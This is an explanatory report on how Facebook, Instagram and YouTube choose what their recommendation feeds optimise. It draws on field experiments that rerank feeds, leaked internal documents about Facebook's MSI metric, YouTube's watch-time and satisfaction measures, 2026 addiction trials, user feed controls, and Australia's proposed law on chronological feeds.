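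The feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, but people in the Twitter audit tended to reject tweets from the other party. The difference may be partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced the 15 posts, and partly because participants were choosing for someone else.

Four participants produced feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two of them wanted educational, trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. The other two approached the task as a social media company would. One said a company's goal is to "get them to stay on the website as long as possible".

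Nobody was paying this participant to increase engagement, but being asked to play the designer may have been enough to make a user adopt a company's goal. That would suggest that the role matters more than the person. However, the participant also saw social media mainly as a source of fun, so personal taste could explain the choice just as well.

### Reordering live feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what 1,256 Americans saw on X during the summer of 2024. This could show what happens when people use a feed every day, which having them rate it for a few minutes can't. *Science* published the work in 2025.

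Participants used X normally for three days, and then a browser extension altered their feeds for a week. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed before the change. The extension moved them down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's order.

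People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. While scrolling, they also rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, out of 100. They did not feel calmer or more excited, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so the results probably don't come from people reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

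Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that any effect would be small. It may be larger than they suggest. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, about a sixth less than the control group's 4.96%. The difference could be chance, but a company that ran the same test on millions of people might find a real loss. A loss of that size could matter to a company, since Meituan's hotel team reported a much smaller change as a success.

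### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much longer experiment that measured well-being directly. The experiment tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The analysis covered 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual order.

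The rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value.
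- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being, as measured by the World Health Organization's five-item index, which includes statements such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". Reordering people's feeds only on their computers, and not on their phones, would be unlikely to change how well they slept. A narrower measure might have picked up smaller benefits.

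The researchers also used a narrower measure. They asked people whether, on each platform, they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. The answers became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average user from the 50th percentile to just above the 48th.

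Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Although Add News was slightly unpleasant for the people who received it, it also produced one of the two clearest reductions in hostility between political parties.

The designers in that experiment were mostly academics with no advertising to sell, and their main goal was to reduce polarization. Their users still had a slightly worse experience. This suggests that any designer with an aim beyond pleasing users, not only a company, can create a gap like this, even when many users would endorse the aim if asked.

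The ranking that moved good-natured posts up and outraged posts down reduced hostility between parties by about as much as Add News did, but without a significant decline in user experience.

Under the outsiders' rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site, so X may not need that ranking to serve its interest in people's time.

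Almost 17,000 people completed the first survey, but only 3,739 completed the last. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which makes the comparison fair for those who stayed. But people who keep an experimental extension installed for months may not resemble those who remove it.

### Where the experiments agree

The studies of X all suggest that its engagement ranking differs from the order users would choose, and in the Twitter audit the difference was clearest for political posts. Both live experiments found that showing people less hostile or more constructive content can slightly improve their feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues also found less anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but answers to weekly questions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed no such effect. Stray and colleagues think too few people may have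 answered for an effect to show.

None of these experiments included the engineers who built the original rankings, so they can show that a ranking conflicts with what users say they value, but not why its designers chose it.

### Long-term effects and shopping

Even six-month experiments may be too short to show the full effects of changing how posts are ranked. Reordering some people's feeds leaves the supply of posts almost unchanged, but if a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and other prominent users might write differently. The benefits could then be larger than these experiments suggest, though they could shrink if people found new ways to attract attention.

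Platforms can run long studies more easily, but they don't always ask people how they feel. The short-video company in the bedtime experiment assigned 10% of its registered users to see the reminders. Luo and colleagues analysed hours of use and the mix of videos people saw, but not sleep or satisfaction.

Evidence is most lacking for shopping and local services. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment that compared personalised rankings with a list of bestsellers. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay, although some people gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people choose, so the estimate can leave out any regret they feel afterwards.

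Job recommenders offer another kind of evidence because researchers can observe whether someone gets hired. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments with job seekers. The first tested whether they responded better to a ranking that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to a ranking based on either alone. The researchers then redesigned the system to take more account of preferences, while keeping predicting hiring as its main objective.

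None of the experiments described here compared a shop's or delivery app's usual ranking with one based on what its customers say they value. A delivery app could rank restaurants for one group of customers by predicted orders, and for another by how they rated their meals the next day. After six months, it could compare the groups' satisfaction, regrets and spending, and how often they found new places to eat.

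## How companies have chosen what their feeds optimise

The engineers who built the original feeds took no part in those experiments, but some of their memos have leaked and some of their managers have testified in court. These records are most complete for Facebook and YouTube. Each company changed what its recommender optimises and said it did so to benefit users.

### Facebook's reasons for a new goal

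In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's product managers a new goal. Until then they had worked on showing people relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

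Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents they had reviewed for *The Wall Street Journal*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professionally made content was part of the problem. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the company drew up its plan quickly in December 2017 and launched it early the next year.

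The ethical and commercial motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If so, what is good for users is also good for the company in the long run. But Facebook could count comments much more easily than it could measure whether they benefited anyone.

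### Points for likes, comments and reactions

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text, earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the total to judge its success and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

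The invented example below leaves out the multipliers.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 200 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Post attacking a politician | 40 | 20 | 30 | 1,040 |

The photo pleases more people, but the attack gets about twice as many points. The 30 comments on the attack count for 900 points whether they contain congratulations or insults.

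Starting in 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A staff member warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. A colleague replied, "It's possible" (Reason, 2021).

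Some commentators thought the newspaper's headline was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five new reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that choosing a less common reaction is a stronger sign of interest than pressing "like". These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook set out to reward anger. But site-wide totals don't determine which posts rise. A post that angers thousands of people gets five points for each "angry" reaction, even if most reactions across the site are "love".

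In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Reason points out that anger is sometimes justified, for instance at a video of police abuse. A company that penalised every angry reaction would hide some posts that people have good reason to see.

### What Facebook's staff found afterwards

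Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had worked for the business. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Some users' experience improved too, because they found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

However, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company therefore had evidence within months that its measure of meaningful interaction could rise while users became less satisfied.

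Publishers complained as well. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say. The list had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals reached few people. Peretti said staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

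Political parties gave similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. According to Facebook's researchers, parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Small feed experiments can't detect such changes in what people post.

Peretti and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. But Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. His reply is a fair objection to blaming Facebook for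 polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address the researchers' finding about reshares.

### The fixes staff proposed, and who decided

In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

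Suppose Ana seldom comments, but her friends would argue furiously in the comments if she shared a certain news story. Downstream MSI counts their predicted comments when ranking the story for Ana. So she may see it because sharing it could start an argument, even if she would get nothing from reading it.

Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

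Facebook users had said their feeds were getting worse, and data scientists at the company had found a likely cause and tested a remedy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made its wider use conditional on engagement. This is some of the clearest evidence that a company goal overrode concerns that staff shared with users. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, told CBS News that the focus on growth "starts at the top with Mark" and spreads to each team.

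This evidence doesn't show what Facebook's other engineers wanted, because it comes from Stepanov's account of a meeting and her team's job was to improve the quality of content. The surveyed users had complained about quality but had not asked for less downstream MSI, so staff had to work out what to change.

The original 2018 decision looks more like a mistake about users. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped that prioritising engagement would bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to foresee how this might backfire. Staff who believed comments were a sign of friendship could share users' values and still choose a bad measure. By 2020 the company knew much more about the measure's effects, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for keeping it.

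### How Facebook reduced the weights

Facebook gradually cut the value of reactions in its feed ranking. By September 2020, they were worth between zero and two points, and "angry" had fallen to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. The cut to "angry" addressed a concern of Facebook's staff and, according to Nieman Lab (2021), did not reduce people's activity on the site.

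Cutting one weight does not necessarily change the order of posts, though. In the example above, setting the weight for "angry" to zero lowers the score of the post attacking the politician by 100 points, to 940. That post still ranks above the wedding photo, which scores 500, because it gets far more of its points from comments than from angry reactions.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook wanted to show less political content partly because of user surveys and partly because of criticism of how people used the platform to organise protests before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.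 It is unclear whether the surveys alone would have been enough.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommender showed everyone the most popular videos. The company then personalised its recommendations and treated a click as a sign that someone wanted to watch a video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, explained on YouTube's blog in 2021 that this failed because people also click on videos that turn out not to be what they want. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, for example, might click on several promising videos and find only a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, and YouTube would count each click as a success.

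YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow writes that the company accepted the drop because it thought giving viewers more value was more important.

Watch time soon became a target for the whole company. In 2013, YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of raising viewing to a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo reported in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026). Engineers had adopted the measure to catch misleading videos, and managers now also used it to judge whether the business was growing fast enough. Measuring watch time could still help a viewer find the Wimbledon highlights, but the target also gave staff a reason to keep that viewer watching afterwards.

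Goodrow acknowledges the problem from personal experience, describing late nights watching random videos instead of learning a language or getting better at cooking. In this respect, the designer and the user wanted the same thing, and both had reason to distrust the measure.

### YouTube starts asking viewers

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News reported that YouTube wanted to keep viewers from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing.

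YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars. A model predicts everyone else's ratings, and engineers check its predictions against survey answers they kept out of its training.

The following invented figures show how the choice of measure can change which video wins. YouTube shows each video to 100 people.

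| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of minutes rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with a misleading title | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Late-night compilation | 12 | 15 | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| Match highlights | 10 | 9 | 90 | 80% | 72 |

The misleading clip gets the most clicks, the compilation gets the most watch time and the highlights get the most valued watch time. The real recommender combines many more signals and weights them differently for each person. For example, it gives little weight to shares from someone who shares everything they watch.

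Valued watch time still favours longer videos. Suppose ten people watch a one-minute explanation of the scoring rules and all give it five stars. That adds up to only ten valued minutes, fewer than for the compilation, even though most of the compilation's viewing time came from people who gave it a low rating. Ratings of single videos also can't capture how someone feels about the whole session. A viewer might give five stars to each of ten videos and still wish they had stopped after the third.

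YouTube also kept measuring time. Fortune reported in 2019 that the company had introduced two new metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which affected more than its recommendations. In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré described measuring satisfaction as an attempt to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, but click-through rate and watch time remained important. According to a current YouTube help page, the recommender's goals are to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

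The evidence on whether staff and users disagreed is weaker for YouTube than for Facebook. Much of the YouTube evidence comes from a manager who helped build the system and was explaining it to the public. According to this manager, staff found that their measures didn't match what viewers wanted and replaced or supplemented them. Someone in that position is unlikely to mention engineers who wanted to make the change sooner, or managers who refused.

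### Values engineering

Satisfaction surveys can't deal with every concern. Goodrow gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube doesn't want to recommend those videos, however highly that person rates them.

YouTube trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on the judgments of human evaluators. The evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. The classifier is then applied to all of YouTube's videos, and the recommender demotes those the classifier labels "borderline", meaning they come close to breaking the rules without doing so. For news, a similar process promotes sources that evaluators consider authoritative.

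In 2021, Stray and colleagues used the term "values engineering" for the practice of identifying one concern, training a classifier for it and adding the result to the ranking. Its main strength is that it works with an existing recommender. Engineers can stop promoting fake cancer cures without a complete theory of what is good for people. They can also test each addition separately and remove it if it does more harm than good.

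YouTube says that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, viewing of those recommended from channels people did not subscribe to fell by 70% in the United States. This shows that the demotion worked, but not that it made viewers better off. An earlier change offers slightly better evidence of a benefit to viewers. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, which is consistent with the company's claim that many viewers find such videos off-putting.

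One weakness is that companies tend to add classifiers one problem at a time. YouTube started with racy and violent videos in 2011, demoted tabloid content in 2015, and then targeted videos of minors in risky situations in 2016 and conspiracy theories in 2019. Companies may never build a classifier for a concern that doesn't become a scandal. For example, the bored customers of the Chinese delivery platform had a real complaint but would have struggled to get a classifier built for it.

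Removing bad items also leaves open what should replace them. As Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022, a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which true stories a recommender should select. After classifiers remove the bad items, the recommender ranks the rest by its usual objective.

The other main weakness is that users seldom take part. They may answer surveys, but the company decides which concerns get a classifier, writes the guidelines and sets the size of the penalty. This matters more for a broad category such as "insensitive or intolerant" content than for violent videos. YouTube says there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation, and that the answer can depend on a person's perspective and background.

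Designers and some users disagree about whether feeds should recommend flat-earth videos. YouTube says its surveys found that borderline content satisfies only a very small share of viewers, so its staff may be siding with most users against a few. They may also be right to do so, since false medical advice can hurt people who never watched the video. But a company could make the same decision after letting viewers, doctors and critics help write the guidelines, which would make its reasons easier to trust.

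### Time goals in court

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made more internal documents public. In early 2026, a case against YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went to trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and alleged that their addictive design had damaged her mental health.

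Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, presented a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Zuckerberg testified that Instagram had since dropped its time goals and now focused on "utility and value".

*Takeaways*, a CNN report by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes a 2022 list of "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg said that milestones were results the company expected if it did good work, not goals, and that time spent was a way to compare Instagram with its competitors. But if people lost promotions or managers changed the product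 when a team missed a milestone, then the milestone was in practice a goal.

An employee with two teenage daughters emailed Zuckerberg to object to his decision to allow filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. She wrote: "I respect your call and I support it", but said she did not think it was the right one. Zuckerberg testified that banning the filters would have been "paternalistic", and that the company had chosen to allow them without recommending them. Because he appealed to users' freedom to express themselves, the decision wasn't simply a choice between users and profit. It concerned a photo tool, not a ranking, but it is a clear example of an employee raising a concern about users and losing the argument.

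Fortune (2026) reported an internal chat in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and staff to "pushers". This suggests that at least one employee shared the worries of the company's critics, though the remark alone doesn't show whether the employee was confessing, complaining or joking.

Goodrow told the same jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, and said that endless scrolling would mean its recommendations had failed. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Lanier replied with company documents that treated engagement as a priority, and told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily* reports that Goodrow also called his own children's viewing "very good" for them. As a witness defending his employer,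 he had an obvious reason to say this, but if he meant it, he applied the same standard to his family as to other people's, and his disagreement with the plaintiff was partly one of personal judgment.

On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in a separate New Mexico case, the Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming the plaintiff by designing their services to be addictive, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July both companies appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

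The verdict strongly suggests that the companies' account did not convince jurors in one person's case. It doesn't establish how much of the harm came from ranking, since the trial also covered features such as autoplay, and it can't show how most users fare.

### Growth and safety at Meta

A larger case, in which four states accused Meta of harming children, reached trial in Oakland that August. A former engineering director testified that Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety (*Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial*, Claims Journal, 2026). His testimony resembles Boland's account of Facebook five years earlier. Both men had left the company, so they could speak more freely, but people who leave may also be more critical than those who stay.

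When Mosseri was asked during his testimony about evidence that Instagram employees had limited how much teen safety data he saw, he said it was "news to me", according to Bell (2026), in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. If staff did filter the data, the gap between users and decision-makers could persist, because even a well-meaning executive can't act on concerns they never hear about. An organisation that rewards growth may also teach employees to keep some findings from executives.

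Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began, so the jury never ruled on this testimony. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement requires several changes for teenagers, including an optional chronological feed, but leaves features such as infinite scroll in place.

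Meta will tighten its daily time limit for teenagers further if its rivals accept similar rules. This condition supports the idea that business pressure shapes these designs, because a company that loses young users to TikTok whenever it limits their use has a reason to keep them scrolling, even if its staff would prefer them to stop.

More trials are likely to produce more evidence. Jury selection in another case, against Meta and Snap, began in Los Angeles on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

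### How the companies defend engagement

The companies' most basic defence is that people use a service more when it benefits them. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that because Instagram is valuable, "people will want to use it more". This is often true. A better search for Wimbledon highlights would probably bring a tennis fan back. But more use doesn't always mean more benefit, and YouTube itself concluded that "not all watchtime is equal".

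The companies also point out that they have given up engagement for quality. Facebook accepted less time spent in 2018, and YouTube accepted fewer views in 2012. These losses count against the claim that the companies always maximise every number they can. But in both cases the company gave up one kind of engagement while pursuing another. Facebook wanted more comments and daily users, and YouTube wanted longer viewing. A harder test is whether a company will accept a loss in the measure it currently cares about most. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI in 2020.

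Goodrow argues that responsibility is good for business, since advertisers avoid borderline videos and the public loses trust in a platform that promotes them. Where this is true, staff can side with users without opposing the company's interests. Users get less protection from this argument when a harmful product is profitable and popular with advertisers.

Finally, the companies object that critics use leaked documents selectively. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that critics were doing this to paint a false picture of Facebook. The objection has some merit, because people who leak documents choose what to copy, journalists choose what to quote, and a memo about a problem is more newsworthy than one about a routine success. Gizmodo, which helped publish the Facebook papers, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented". The titles it lists include surveys about MSI and work to reduce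 the effect of angry reactions, so staff were studying some of the problems that critics later raised.

Trials reduce this difficulty because each side can respond to the other's documents. Meta's lawyer presented a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told Apple's chief executive that he wanted technology to improve people's well-being. But even a sincere email is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than a decision about what to launch when two measures conflict. Outsiders still see few such decisions. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's data and internal documents to check the promised changes. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

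## Feed controls, opt-outs and the rules that require them

Outsiders rarely see how a company chooses its ranking, but users can now change some of what the company shows them. In October 2025, Instagram began testing one such control, "Your Algorithm", on Reels, its short videos. It added the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook expanded its own version in October. Some governments also require platforms to let people turn personalised ranking off.

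### What users can change

Instagram shows people a list of topics it has inferred from their activity in the app, and they can edit the list to change their recommendations. Someone who watched a dozen videos about knee surgery before an operation could remove the topic after recovering.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that an update lets Facebook users type what they want to see in the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. This helps because a person who rejects a cookery video may dislike the presenter, the recipe or cookery in general.

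Neither tool lets users change the ranking objective. *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide from the social media software company Postoria, explains that language models interpret people's requests alongside existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Meta gave no formula in its announcement for how much the requests count.

Suppose a user asks for more gardening, and Facebook responds by adding one point to every gardening post. A guide to pruning rises from 2 points to 3. An argument about hosepipe bans, which the system predicts will attract many comments, rises from 3.5 to 4.5. The user sees more gardening posts, but the argument still ranks above the guide. The user could also type "fewer arguments", and a language model could probably work out which posts to move down, but Meta would set the weight that determines how far they move. In the experiments with feeds ranked by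 chosen values, users set the weights themselves.

In late June, Mosseri described four more ideas for Your Algorithm. One would let people pull down the home screen to open their topic list, and another would place the controls between Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, judged that the experiments did not address some of users' biggest requests. Easier access to a topic list doesn't help someone who wants to stop seeing recommendations altogether. Instagram brought back a chronological feed of followed accounts in 2022, but people had to select it each time they opened the app.

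### Whether the controls work

Little public data exists on how many people use these controls. Mosseri said Instagram was looking for ways to make users aware of Your Algorithm, so presumably many had not found it.

There is better evidence on whether such controls work, though it concerns YouTube. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube then recommended similar videos.

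| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in similar recommendations, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People who sent YouTube "Not interested" feedback still got about 89 videos similar to those they had rejected for every 100 recommended to people whose button did nothing. YouTube replied that it deliberately avoids filtering out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. The company was treating the button as one more piece of evidence, whereas many users probably thought they were giving an instruction.

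Viewers sometimes want similar videos, so even a perfect control would not remove them all. The volunteers had also chosen to join a study about regrettable recommendations, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Meta's new tools collect more detail than a single button press and might work better, but confirming that would take a comparable test.

### The dispute over chronological feeds

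On 8 September 2026, the Australian government published a draft law that would let social media users choose a default feed without personalised recommendations. Two days later, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists at a briefing that when people switch ranking off, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply. He attributed this to companies, brands and publishers taking over a chronological feed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. Mosseri had called the briefing to launch a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*. He also said that creators who rely on Instagram to reach an audience would suffer.

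Outside researchers have tested a chronological feed on Instagram and Facebook with Meta's cooperation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part got either the usual ranking or the newest posts first.

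The researchers compared participants' daily use with that of the average American user of each platform. On Facebook, people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which works out to about 21% less time than the group with the usual ranking. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, a difference of about 11%.

The 11% and 50% figures may be compatible. Mosseri gave an upper limit, and "engagement" can include likes and comments as well as time. Instagram also relies more on posts from strangers than it did in 2020, so removing recommendations now takes away more of what people see.

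The chronological feed had mixed results for users who value both civility and accuracy. Facebook users saw less uncivil content and more from politically moderate friends. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds on Facebook and by more than a fifth on Instagram, and political content increased on both. This is partly because companies rank posts for engagement but also use classifiers to demote dubious ones, and ordering a feed only by time removes that demotion.

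The experiment found no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ranking used in the experiment therefore differed somewhat from Meta's normal ranking, and the comparison may overstate how well the normal ranking limited untrustworthy sources.

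### A worse service or less compulsion

Constantin argues that Mosseri's warning supports the Australian law, because Mosseri predicts that people will spend less time on the platform and legislators regard that time as the harm. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, likewise suggests that lower engagement could be a net benefit to society. Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer a feed without algorithms but then use it less. In the two-selves model, use would fall if ranking had been keeping people on the platform after they wanted to leave, but it would also fall if the chronological feed were boring.

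Constantin's argument doesn't address Mosseri's claim about satisfaction, which concerns users' experience as well as Meta's interests. An older company test gives that claim some support. According to Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021), Facebook all but turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in 2018, and those users hid 50% more posts, a fairly clear sign that they didn't want them. They also spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something interesting, whereas participants in the election experiment spent less time. If a worse feed can either increase or reduce use, time spent can't show which feed is better for people.

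A fall in satisfaction may also be partly temporary. Constantin points out that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Users have had little reason to unfollow prolific accounts while ranking hid most of their posts. Someone who switches to a chronological feed might need a few weeks to unfollow these accounts, and a short test would measure their satisfaction only before they had done so.

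To test whether people use an app less with a chronological feed because it is less compulsive or because it is a worse service, researchers could give people the ranked and chronological feeds for several weeks each, in random order. A few days after each period, they would ask participants, outside the app, whether their time on it had been well spent and what they had done with any time they saved. Participants would then choose which feed to keep for the next month. If those who had used the app less with the chronological feed still chose it, and were pleased with the choice a month later, that would suggest it was less compulsive. If most chose the ranked feed and reported no regret, the chronological feed was probably a worse service. The researchers would also have to follow people who left the app.

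A chronological feed does little to help people escape compulsive use if they switch to another app's ranked feed. In the election experiment, some Instagram users with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

Offering a chronological feed may be worthwhile even if the average user is less satisfied with it. In an invented example, 100 people all rate their ranked feed 7 out of 10, while 80 of them would rate a chronological feed 4 and the other 20 would rate it 9. Moving everyone to the chronological feed would lower the average rating from 7 to 5. Letting people choose would raise it to 7.4, provided they know which feed they would prefer. Mosseri's figures are therefore a better argument against imposing a chronological feed than against offering one.

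### Australia's law

The Australian government's September proposal would require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want their default feed to show personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, told reporters that this should be users' choice, "not big tech's choice" (Australian Government, *Doorstop Canberra*).

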